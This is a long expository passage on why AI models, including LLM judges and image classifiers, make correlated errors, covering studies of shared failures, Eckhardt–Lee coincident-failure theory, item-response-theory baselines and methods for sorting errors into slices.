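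Kim and colleagues tested language models as judges of other models, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. A tested model gains a point whenever it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Its score is too high if the gains outnumber the losses.

Suppose a judge marks an answer correct only when it matches its own. The judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%. Both are right on 55%, and only the weaker model is right on 5%. Both are wrong on 15%, including 9% where they give the same wrong answer. The weaker model scores 55% + 9% = 64%, four percentage points above its true accuracy. Without the matching wrong answers, it would score 55%. A model stronger than the judge has more correct answers that the judge can mark wrong, and even a perfect model would score only 80%.

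Judges on HELM tended to score weaker models too high and stronger ones too low. They overrated weaker models from their own developer or family by an especially large margin. Leaving the judge out of a ranking does not solve this, because related models and others with similar errors still benefit.

In practice, language models acting as judges usually read a written answer instead of comparing option letters with their own choice. Goel and colleagues therefore selected 8,707 questions that also make sense without options. They had 39 models answer each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers without an answer key, and the study measured similarity between models from their multiple-choice answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84.

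Much of this correlation reflects the models' ability, since a good judge should give better models higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had been right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Among judges of the same family, the link with similarity was weaker for larger models, but it remained for all nine judges.

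Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where its errors were less similar to the weaker model's, even after they allowed for the gap in accuracy (a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and improvement). They did not make any model less similar while keeping its ability the same, so neither this result nor the one for judges proves that similarity is the cause.

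### Whether family still matters in 2026

The models in those studies are now old. More recently, *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models on 483 passages from companies' annual reports. Each model had to assign each passage to one of 11 accounting relationships, such as the link between a company's assets and its tax. Three accounting experts had decided which answers were acceptable. The table gives the published failure overlaps, with chance levels and kappas calculated from the same counts.

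| Pair | Errors of each | Shared errors | Failure overlap | Overlap by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B | 77 and 77 | 60 | 63.8% | 9% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 12B | 77 and 81 | 58 | 58.0% | 9% | 0.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 35 and 35 | 27 | 62.8% | 4% | 0.75 |

The two Qwen models have the same developer, family and size, but they share only two more errors than Qwen3.6-27B shares with a Google model less than half its size. The sample of 483 passages is too small to tell these overlaps apart reliably, since each is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. The errors of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overlap about as much as those of the two Qwen models, although the Claude and GPT models make fewer than half as many errors and would share far fewer by chance.

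This doesn't rule out a family effect among the strongest models. The published overlaps cover only the best model of each family and one extra Qwen model, so they don't show whether Claude Fable 5.1 is closer to another Claude model than to GPT-6 Astra. Some shared errors may also come from debatable labels, since the experts' agreement with one another was 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

One passage describes a company that spent money it had raised by issuing shares and bonds. One model from each of six families (Gemini, Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen) chose the same wrong relationship for this passage, though other models from each family got it right. Mehra and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

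At least one of the 44 models was right on all but two of the 483 passages, but this is weak evidence that the models complement one another. The nine least accurate models were each right on 9% to 42% of the passages. If their successes were independent, at least one of the nine would be right on about 94% of the passages, often by luck. The errors that strong models share are more relevant to anyone who wants to use one strong model to check another.

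### When size mattered more than family

In a November 2026 fact-checking study, two models from different families made more similar errors than two from the same family. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave four models 300 claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. The models could judge each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". Because kappa depends on accuracy, the table also shows the highest kappa that each pair's accuracies would allow.

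| Pair | Kappa | Highest possible kappa | Same wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 | about 0.8 | 65 of 88 joint failures |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | 0.51 | about 0.8 | 62 of 88 |
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | 0.78 | about 1.0 | 115 of 124 |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron 30B | 0.52 | about 0.6 | 109 of 132 |
| Gemma 31B and Nemotron 30B | 0.51 | about 0.6 | 104 of 132 |
| Qwen 9B and Nemotron 30B | 0.28 | about 0.5 | 57 of 94 |

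The small Qwen model agreed with a majority vote of five of its own readings with a kappa of 0.83. The larger Qwen model and Gemma agreed with each other almost as much. The small Qwen model agreed no more with the larger Qwen model than with Gemma. Nemotron, from NVIDIA, also agreed closely with both of the other large models, relative to the agreement its accuracy allowed.

The main reason seems to be that some models reach a verdict more readily than others. The larger Qwen model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, and the small one on 93. One claim was that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the prison sentences but did not name the men. The small Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while the larger one and Gemma both found the evidence insufficient. The instructions required evidence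 for the whole claim, so the larger models may have followed them more strictly.

Different instructions might therefore have produced a different pattern. The researchers developed their instructions with the small Qwen model, and they ran all four models in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The result shows that models from different families do not necessarily make independent errors, but it does not show that size generally matters more than family.

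Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which some models propose quotations as evidence and another, the auditor, decides what each quotation proves. With the larger Qwen model proposing, they compared auditors on the claims that this model had misjudged on its own. The procedure was also wrong in 24 of the 52 such cases it decided with a Qwen auditor of the same size, and in 32 of 59 with Gemma. The difference is too small to show that Gemma was worse, but there is no evidence here that an auditor from another family is more independent. The procedure's errors overlapped least with those of the larger Qwen model when the small Qwen model was the auditor (a kappa of 0.34, compared with 0.54 for Gemma).

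### Predicting joint failure from how models write

If family names are a poor guide, the models' own text may be a better one. Tieman and Markou tested whether differences in how 38 models write predict which pairs will later fail together. Their method looks for repeated patterns in the text, without interpreting its meaning:

1. Collect about 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts.
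2. Compress one response from each of two models, first separately and then joined together. The more patterns they share, the less space the joined text needs.
3. Repeat this with the characters of each response shuffled, which keeps how often each one occurs but destroys their order.
4. Remove the part of the difference that the shuffled text predicts. The remainder reflects how the two models arrange their text.

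The distance in step 2 between responses x and y is (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)), where C is the compressed size and xy is the two responses joined together. If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 800 bytes together, their distance is (800 − 400)/500, or 0.8.

The researchers compared the remaining differences with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, after correcting for chance. They also controlled for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer failures on every benchmark, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the correlation was −0.340. The corrected rate of shared wrong answers was 0.167 among roughly the fifth of pairs with the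 most similar writing, compared with 0.086 among those with the most different writing.

This is useful because the prompts were unrelated to the test questions, and the method needs no access to a model's weights or training data. But the relationship is modest. A correlation of −0.340 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the pairs' ranks, and the result was clearly different from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks.

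The result also depends on the correction for shuffled text. Without it, pairs with a greater distance shared slightly more failures rather than fewer. Tieman and Markou interpret the corrected distance as a sign of different processes behind the text, but it could also reflect stylistic habits from similar training. Their main analysis also did not control for developer, so the distance may predict shared failures partly because related models write alike.

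### Forecasts and calculations

Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models answered 500 everyday calculation problems. The correlations between their patterns of right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.65.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, but leaving out 154 questions on which all three were very confident and right made little difference to the correlations.

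These figures partly reflect how hard the events were to predict. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because they miss each outcome by the same amount, but that correlation isn't evidence of a shared misconception. Spiro notes that correlations between people's errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other tasks. Without individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions, the study can't show that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's.

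All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This shared bias is in addition to their correlated errors, because a correlation ignores errors that are constant across questions. The models may have learned some of their errors from human text. Before the release of ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters tended to be too high or too low on similar subjects to the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlation is based on just five subject categories.

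### Original and altered versions of the same questions

None of these studies tested whether models' errors become more or less alike after a known shift. Testing this would require giving several model families original and altered versions of the same questions and comparing which questions each model fails. The alterations could include new numbers in maths problems, new rules for a familiar game, or translation into a language with little training text. A search for such studies from 2025 and 2026 found none, though some may exist.

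The closest work uses school maths problems. An earlier benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, turned 100 problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to make 50 new versions of each. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that all 25 models did worse on the new versions, and presented this as evidence that language models don't truly reason. If that interpretation is right, models from every developer would have the same weakness.

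Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the original models. After accounting for the relatedness of answers to versions of the same problem, they found a statistically significant change for only eight models. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers controlled for this, the change remained significant for only four of the eight. Models without a significant change may still have been affected, since 100 original problems may be too few to detect a small drop.

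The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. The researchers varied the worked examples that they gave each model before the problem:

- Microsoft's phi-2 no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests trouble with large numbers.
- Google's gemma-2b improved when the examples listed every quantity first, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
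- Google's newer gemma-2-9b did worse on the new versions only with the original examples, which suggests that it relied on patterns learned in training.
- Meta's Llama-3-8B often gave no answer when the examples used an unfamiliar format, as if it could not follow the format and solve the problem together.

Two models from one developer thus appeared to have different weaknesses. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are guesses based on the models' answers. All the models are also old and fairly small, and the study did not compare which problems each model failed. Two models with different weaknesses could still fail the same problems, for example if those problems contain both large numbers and many quantities.

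*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of alteration at five levels to the original 100 problems. It measures how each model fails as well as how much accuracy it loses. Researchers could make the missing comparison by matching answers to tests like this across models.

Suppose two models solve the same 80 original problems. After a change, one fails on 20 of these and the other on 16. If the new failures were independent, the models would share about four of them. Sharing twelve would mean that the change tends to make both models fail on the same problems, either because they have a common weakness or because the change made those problems harder for any model. Repeating the comparison for pairs within and across families would show whether models in the same family share more of the new failures. Researchers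 would also need to run the original problems several times to separate new failures from ordinary variation between runs.

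## Whether shared failures come from hard inputs or shared flaws

Two models may fail on the same inputs because those inputs are hard for any model, or because the models share a flaw. Counts of failures on a single test can't separate these explanations. In an earlier example, two models failed on the same 100 of 1,000 images, and each failed independently on 10% of the other 900. That example attributed the failures on the 100 images to a shared flaw, but they could also be explained by difficulty, the probability that a model drawn from a stated population fails on an input. A difficulty of 100% for those images and 10% for the rest would predict exactly the same errors.

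### How unequal difficulty makes failures coincide

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they considered running several separately written programs at once in critical systems such as flight control. They hoped that the programs would rarely fail on the same input. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that even if the programmers work independently, their programs fail together more often than they would by chance, unless all inputs are equally difficult.

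Their model has two random steps. The first draws programs from the population of all programs that developers might write for a task, and the second draws an input from those that occur in use. Let d(x) be the share of the population that fails on input x. On any one input, two separately drawn programs fail independently, so both fail with probability d(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d.

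The first term is the probability of a shared failure if failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if d is the same for every input that occurs. Unequal difficulty is therefore enough to produce correlated failures, even if the programmers never communicate or copy each other. The same reasoning applies to AI models if training runs take the place of programmers.

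Suppose a randomly drawn model has a 2% chance of failing on each of 90% of inputs, and a 60% chance on each of the other 10%, the hard inputs. One model fails on 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 7.8% of inputs. Two models both fail on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 3.6%, which is six times the 0.6% expected under independence. This happens because one model's failure is evidence that the input is hard. It raises the probability that the input is hard from 10% to 77%, and the second model's chance of failing from 7.8% to 47%.

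A distribution shift might change the mix of easy and hard inputs. The table shows the result for three mixes.

| Share of hard inputs | One model fails | Two fail together | Expected if independent | Failure overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 31% | 18% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 60% | 36% | 36% | 0.43 | 0 |

The models are the same in every row. When the share of hard inputs rises from 10% to 50%, joint failures become five times as common, but their ratio to the independence baseline falls from six to less than two. Kappa barely changes. If every input is hard, kappa drops to zero because difficulty no longer varies, even though failure overlap is at its highest. A shift can therefore raise joint failures or lower kappa just by changing the mix of inputs.

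The theorem describes an average over many possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs may still fail on entirely different inputs.

Experiments with real programs are consistent with the theorem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that 27 people had written for the same missile-defence task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In 1990, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that even apparently different logical errors could cause correlated failures, which suggests that some inputs were difficult for several parts of the task.

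In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents built on models from several developers. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the written specification. Ambiguity doesn't fit neatly into either hard inputs or shared flaws, because the input may be easy once the instructions are clear, and the flaw is in the instructions rather than the agents. Rewriting the ambiguous passages and asking the agents to start again would show how many of the joint failures the ambiguity causes.

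### Models built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. If d_A and d_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = (mean of d_A) × (mean of d_B) + covariance of d_A and d_B.

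Programs built by two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because the covariance between the methods' failure rates across inputs, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose each method's programs fail 60% of the time on a hard tenth of inputs and 2% of the time on the rest. If both methods have the same hard inputs, two programs, one from each method, fail together on 3.6% of inputs. If only half of the hard inputs are the same, they fail together on 2.0%. If none are the same, they fail together on 0.3%, which is lower than the 0.6% expected under independence.

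This last case may be rare in practice. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) says that nobody could then justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. It cites one negative value calculated from experimental data, but calls that example rather contrived. The covariance calculated from Knight and Leveson's programs was positive.

Model categories can take the place of methods in this formula. Comparing the average rate of joint failure within two categories with the rate across them gives

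(mean of d_A² + mean of d_B²)/2 − mean of d_A·d_B = ½ × mean of (d_A − d_B)².

The right-hand side can't be negative, so if the models in each category are independent draws, two models from the same category will, on average, fail together at least as often as two from different categories. The gap is large only if the categories differ in which inputs are hard for them. Inputs that are hard for both categories add to joint failures both within and across them, which may be why categories sometimes seem to matter so little.

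### Adding difficulty to the baseline

Researchers who want to subtract the effect of difficulty from real results first have to estimate it. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together from a table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

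P(correct) = Φ(aθ + b).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is how easy the question is, and a is how strongly success on it depends on ability. Φ reverses the probit scaling used for accuracy lines, turning the result back into a probability. If a = 1, a model with an ability of 0.5 has a predicted success rate of 84% on an easy question (b = 0.5) and 31% on a hard one (b = −1). A weaker model with an ability of −0.5 has predicted rates of 50% and 7% on the same questions.

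The analyst then subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stronger model's remainder is −0.84 if it fails on the easy question but only −0.31 if it fails on the hard one, where failure was more likely. When two models' remainders are correlated across questions, the models have more in common than their abilities and the questions' difficulty can explain.

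Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this method to results from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues had allowed for some questions being harder than others. When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline, the excess correlations shrank greatly on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. They also fitted a version that treated every question as equally difficult. This gave correlations at least as high as the earlier measures had, so the allowance for difficulty must have caused the drop.

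In their main analysis, the researchers count each answer option as a separate item, which gives 56,168 items on the HELM leaderboard. A model is "correct" on a wrong option if it doesn't choose it, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a hard item. This baseline therefore also accounts for much of the agreement that arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The results were similar when the researchers used whole questions as items.

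On this evidence, many of the errors language models seemed to share may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. However, the researchers estimated that difficulty using the same models whose similarity they were measuring.

### Why estimated difficulty can hide a shared flaw

If every model in a study has the same blind spot, all of them fail on the affected questions, and those questions are estimated to be extremely hard. The baseline then predicts the failures, so they give no evidence that the models are alike. If the study had included a model without the blind spot, its correct answers would have lowered the estimated difficulty, and the other models would have failed more often than the baseline predicted.

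Jo and colleagues showed that whether models' errors appear related can depend on which models they used to estimate the difficulty of the inputs. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000: 40 random forests, 15 neural networks and two logistic regressions (simple models that add up weighted inputs). When they estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, the forests' errors appeared almost unrelated. As they added the other kinds of model, correlations among the forests' errors emerged. On the language-model benchmark HELM, the errors of OpenAI's models likewise seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed those models alone, but not after they added models from other developers.

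In the final step of the income experiment, the researchers added 25 simulated models, each with the same chance of being right about every person in the data. Every case is equally difficult for these models, so including them narrows the range of estimated difficulty. This makes the real models' agreement look more excessive, whatever its cause. The step shows how strongly the baseline depends on the choice of models, but not how much the random forests have in common.

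More variety also makes the estimates more stable. Jo and colleagues prove that if two sets of abilities and difficulties give predictions that differ by at most a small amount ε, the sets differ by at most Cε/√h, ignoring changes of scale that leave every prediction the same. Here C is a constant, and h measures how much the models and questions vary in the direction where they vary least. When the models are nearly alike, h is small, and very different estimates of difficulty fit the data almost equally well.

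The HELM results could therefore mean either that the models fail almost independently once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are so alike that the difficulty estimates include the effects of their shared flaws. The researchers say their two experiments can't show which explanation is right.

### A baseline that can explain anything

An analyst could go further and give each model several abilities, such as one for mathematics and another for reading. Each added ability lets the baseline explain more of the agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that this process has no natural stopping point, because for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline makes the models independent.

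With m models, at most 2^m question types are enough to make the models' results independent given the type. To prove this, let each question's type be the pattern of right and wrong answers the models give. Three models can produce eight patterns, such as "only the first two are right". On questions of that type, the models have success probabilities of 1, 1 and 0. The type leaves nothing to chance, so the results are independent. This baseline fits the data perfectly, but only because it restates them.

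Realistic baselines move towards this extreme as they grow. A second theorem shows that if richer baselines fit the data more and more closely, the unexplained covariance between any two models shrinks to zero. When the researchers raised the number of abilities in steps from 1 to 64, the unexplained correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards.

A statistical fit therefore can't determine how much agreement is excessive. Jo and colleagues recommend that analysts use theory to decide which sources of agreement the baseline should account for, then check whether their conclusions hold under several reasonable baselines. Most people would accept agreement as ordinary if it comes from two models both being good at mathematics, but a study of shared failures should detect agreement that comes from their being versions of the same original model.

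To apply this advice, the researchers gave each model two abilities and plotted the results. On HELM, the models lay close to a single line that followed overall accuracy, so the researchers could not tell from the plot how much the models share. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that accuracy did not explain well. Their accuracies on different types of question gave no sign that the clusters reflected specialisation. The clusters seemed instead to follow who had contributed the models, which family they belonged to and how they had been developed. The researchers therefore left the second ability out of the baseline, because it would have counted the effects of common origin as skill. They conclude that the open models share some errors for reasons other than difficulty.

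The researchers based this conclusion on a visual comparison they made after seeing the clusters, and the models may have specialised in ways that the leaderboard's question types don't capture. Still, the conclusion is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that models with the same developer or architecture give the same wrong answer more often.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives similar evidence from 12 newer models on commonsense questions, some of which depend on noticing a missing prerequisite. The models' sets of failed questions clustered partly by capability and partly by how developers had trained the models. The study also estimated each question's difficulty but did not adjust the failure overlaps for it.

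### Images that nearly every network gets right or wrong

Difficulty varies so much between ordinary photographs that it can hide differences between models. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet and changed one factor at a time, such as the architecture, the order of the training images or the random starting weights. Error consistency with the original network was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture made little more difference than small random variations in the hardware's calculations.

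All 13 networks in this comparison were right on 48.2% of the test images, and all were wrong on 14.3%. Their average accuracy was about 69%. If their errors had been independent and the images equally difficult, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of the 50,000 images and all wrong on almost none.

The pattern was similar for eleven much more varied models, including a transformer, a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images, and CLIP. At most one of the eleven was wrong on 46.0% of the images, which the researchers call "trivial", and at most one was right on 11.5%, which they call "impossible". Wrong labels account for only a small part of the impossible group.

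Meding and colleagues then removed the trivial and impossible images and compared the models on the rest. Error consistency fell sharply, to close to zero for many pairs of models. They conclude that the models do classify images differently, but that the many trivial and impossible images hide the differences. They add that removing these images doesn't guarantee a drop in consistency, because any two models could still agree on the remaining ones.

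However, the removal also discards the evidence of any flaw that all the models share. In the example of 1,000 images at the start of this section, two models have a kappa of 0.47. If 13 such models were tested, all of them would fail on the same 100 images, which would count as impossible. Removing every image on which the models were unanimous would lower kappa between two of them to about −0.04, whether the 100 images were truly hard or exposed a shared flaw. The experiment therefore shows that models differ on images of intermediate difficulty, but not why they all fail on the impossible ones.

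Two experiments with people give some idea why. In the first, people with no experience of machine learning looked at one trivial and one impossible image and guessed which was easier for a neural network. They were right 81% of the time. In the second, eight people described a sample of images from the trivial, impossible and intermediate groups. The table shows the networks' accuracy on images with each description.

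| People's description of the image | Networks' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Has a clear main object category | 64% |
| May have one | 44% |
| Has none | 37% |
| Shows the objects in a normal way | 61% |
| Shows them in a slightly odd way | 55% |
| Shows them in a very odd way | 34% |

Some impossible images are thus hard for people too. If a photograph shows several objects and none is clearly the main one, a person might also choose a different label from the one the dataset's makers wanted. But when an object is oddly presented, such as a chair seen from below, people may recognise it themselves and still correctly predict that a network will fail. Those predictions show that people know where networks are weak, even when they don't find the images hard themselves.

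### Experiments that change the supposed cause

The cause of correlated errors is rarely clear from the errors themselves. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 small language models gave rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average for the question. But different models' average errors on each question were strongly correlated, at 0.83 on the raw figures and 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less affected by extreme quantities. Models of the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than others.

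The study names three possible causes: similar training text, the way the questions were constructed, and mistakes in the answer key. An audit ruled out answer-key mistakes as the main cause, but it could not separate the other two. Spiro suggests that shared web text, training on human feedback and similar architectures might explain correlated forecasting errors, but does not test these explanations.

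A better experiment changes one suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. If researchers change the models but not the inputs, a change in the shared failures can't come from the inputs becoming harder. They can also keep the models the same and change one cue in the inputs. The main candidates for a shared flaw are shortcuts, inherited components, distillation and a common preference for simple features.

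**Shortcuts learned from common data.** If the same cue predicts the label in everyone's training data, many models may learn to rely on it. The experiment with stars and moons changed one such cue, the objects' position. Shape still identified every object, so the new images were hard only for a model that relied on position.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) used the same algorithm to train eight models to predict house prices, leaving out a different feature each time. The models that lacked only a minor feature, such as the age of the housing or the number of households, made strongly correlated errors. These models all kept longitude, latitude and median income, the three most useful features. This suggests that models err alike when they depend on the same strong features. But all eight models had at least moderately correlated errors,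 and part of that correlation probably comes from districts whose prices none of the features can predict.

The same researchers also trained different algorithms on the same 2,000 small photographs. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors with each other, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of decision-tree methods and simpler networks. All the models had the same training data and test images, so the differences between pairs must come from the models. Differences in accuracy may explain some of this variation, and the test had only 500 images.

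**Inherited components.** Developers often build several models from one pretrained model, so the models begin with many of the same weights. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP, starting their final layers from either the same weights or different ones. The copies shared more of their new errors when the starting weights were the same. Because the test images were the same in both cases, this is some of the clearest evidence that a shared component can cause shared errors. However, it concerns only the final layer, since every copy inherited the rest of CLIP.

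In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. To test this, researchers could choose two teachers that get different images wrong, then train two otherwise identical students on the same images, each with one teacher's labels. If each student repeats its own teacher's mistakes on new images, but not the other teacher's, distillation must be the cause. Goel and colleagues trained stronger language models on weaker models' labels and reported how much the students improved, but that doesn't show which mistakes the students copied.

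One possible explanation for shared failures is that networks with different designs all learn a simple cue before a complicated one, even if both predict the label equally well. Meding and colleagues note that models often learn training examples in the same order, which would fit this explanation but would also happen if some examples were easier for any learner. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training varied architectures on images in which a simple cue and a complicated one always agree, then testing them on images in which the cues disagree. If every architecture followed the simple cue, they would all share a preference for it. Researchers could then add training images in which only the complicated cue works, to see whether the shared failures disappear.

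Changing the format of a test can also expose a flaw that looks like missing knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 language models tended to get right or wrong together. The questions in such a group might require the same knowledge. Ali then rotated the answer options so that each answer appeared under a different letter. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern followed the letters instead of the questions, so it came from a preference for certain letters.

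Much of the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation. The remaining pattern was barely stronger than chance would produce, and Ali linked it to the same small model and to two pairs of near-identical models. Testers can also create such patterns. Separate answers from a single model showed no detectable grouping, but grouping appeared when all the questions in a run used the same random seed or worked examples.

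### Hard for which models

An input's difficulty is always relative to a population of programs, even in Eckhardt and Lee's original model. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an invented population of four possible programs. One input has a difficulty of 0.6, because 60% of the time developers would write one of the two programs that fail on it. If developers changed their methods and never wrote those two programs, the input's difficulty would fall to zero. The same failures can therefore be attributed to a hard input within one population and to a shared flaw when that population is compared with another.

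*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how difficult language models find the same questions in different languages. The average correlation between difficulty rankings in different languages was only 0.48 for maths problems and 0.47 for a general knowledge test. Within each language, estimates from two separate halves of the models agreed well, so random variation is not the main reason for the low correlations. The content of a question therefore determines only part of its difficulty for these models. The rest may come from how much text in each language the models learned from, or from translations that made some questions clearer or more confusing. Changing the language can alter the difficulty of individual questions as well as the mix of easy and hard ones.

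To tell whether shared failures come from hard inputs or shared flaws, researchers need to compare the models with an outside reference, such as people or models with very different training. If a much stronger model succeeds where a group of weaker ones fails, the inputs may simply have been hard. Success by a reference that is less accurate overall than the group is stronger evidence of a shared flaw.

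Suppose ten networks are each right on 80% of a set of images but all fail on the same 100. People are right on 75% of the whole set but on 90 of those 100. If the 100 images were hard in general, people should have done worse on them than on the rest. Likewise, in item response theory, if performance depends on a single ability that helps on every question, a weaker test-taker should never have a better chance than a stronger one on any question. A few exceptions could be luck, but a consistent reversal on a recognisable group of inputs means the stronger models lack something the weaker test-taker has.

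Results on shifted images suggest that many of the failures convolutional networks share come from a common flaw in the networks, though the results do not identify its cause. Meding and colleagues report that the average error consistency between networks in the 2020 experiments was 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 on the three sets of shifted images. The networks therefore largely failed on the same images as one another. On the cue-conflict images, however, ResNet-50 was much less consistent with people than people were with one another, so the images the networks got wrong were mostly not the ones people found hard.

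A model with different training can also serve as the reference, such as ALIGN, whose failures Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared with a ResNet-50's. If ALIGN classifies an image correctly and several ResNets don't, the image isn't impossible for every network. If ALIGN also fails, the image may be hard in general, or ALIGN may have a different problem, such as not having learned how ImageNet's makers used a label. A reference is most useful when researchers know what it shares with the models under study and what it lacks.

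For large language models, a suitable reference is harder to find. Models from different developers may have learned from much of the same web text, and few people could answer thousands of specialist questions across dozens of subjects. Jo and colleagues suggest that adding more varied models, such as openly released ones, might show what the HELM models have in common. The added models would help only if they lacked the flaw in question, and they might share a flaw learned from widely used web text.

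## How errors are sorted to find weaknesses that many models share

A measure of overlap shows how often two models fail on the same inputs, but not what those inputs have in common. To find out, researchers sort errors by a property that people can describe, such as a small object in a picture or a question that needs unit conversion. They call the inputs that share such a property a slice. If many models make unusually many errors on the same slice, they share a weakness.

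Researchers can sort errors using people's descriptions of the inputs, rules about the wrong answers, or an algorithm that searches for groups with many errors. The choice affects which weaknesses they can find.

### Factors that people annotate

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, asked trained annotators to describe all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images. The method has four steps:

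1. For each class, choose the three images that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly with the most confidence. These serve as typical examples.
2. Show an annotator another image of the class beside the typical ones. The annotator ticks which of 16 factors differ, such as pose, background, size, lighting, texture or occlusion (something blocking the object), and describes the difference in words.
3. Keep one main factor per image, the ticked factor closest in meaning to the written description.
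4. Compare a model's error rate on the images with each main factor to its error rate on all images.

The third step matters because annotators ticked a different pose for about 80% of the images and a different background for 71%. Factors that apply to nearly everything would say little about why a model fails. The fourth step gives the error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images).

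A ratio of 1 means the model's error rate on images with a given feature is the same as its error rate on all images. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual type or breed within a class) were between 2.02 and 2.11. The model was wrong on about a third of those images, compared with 16% of all images. It did well on images with unusual poses, patterns and brightness.

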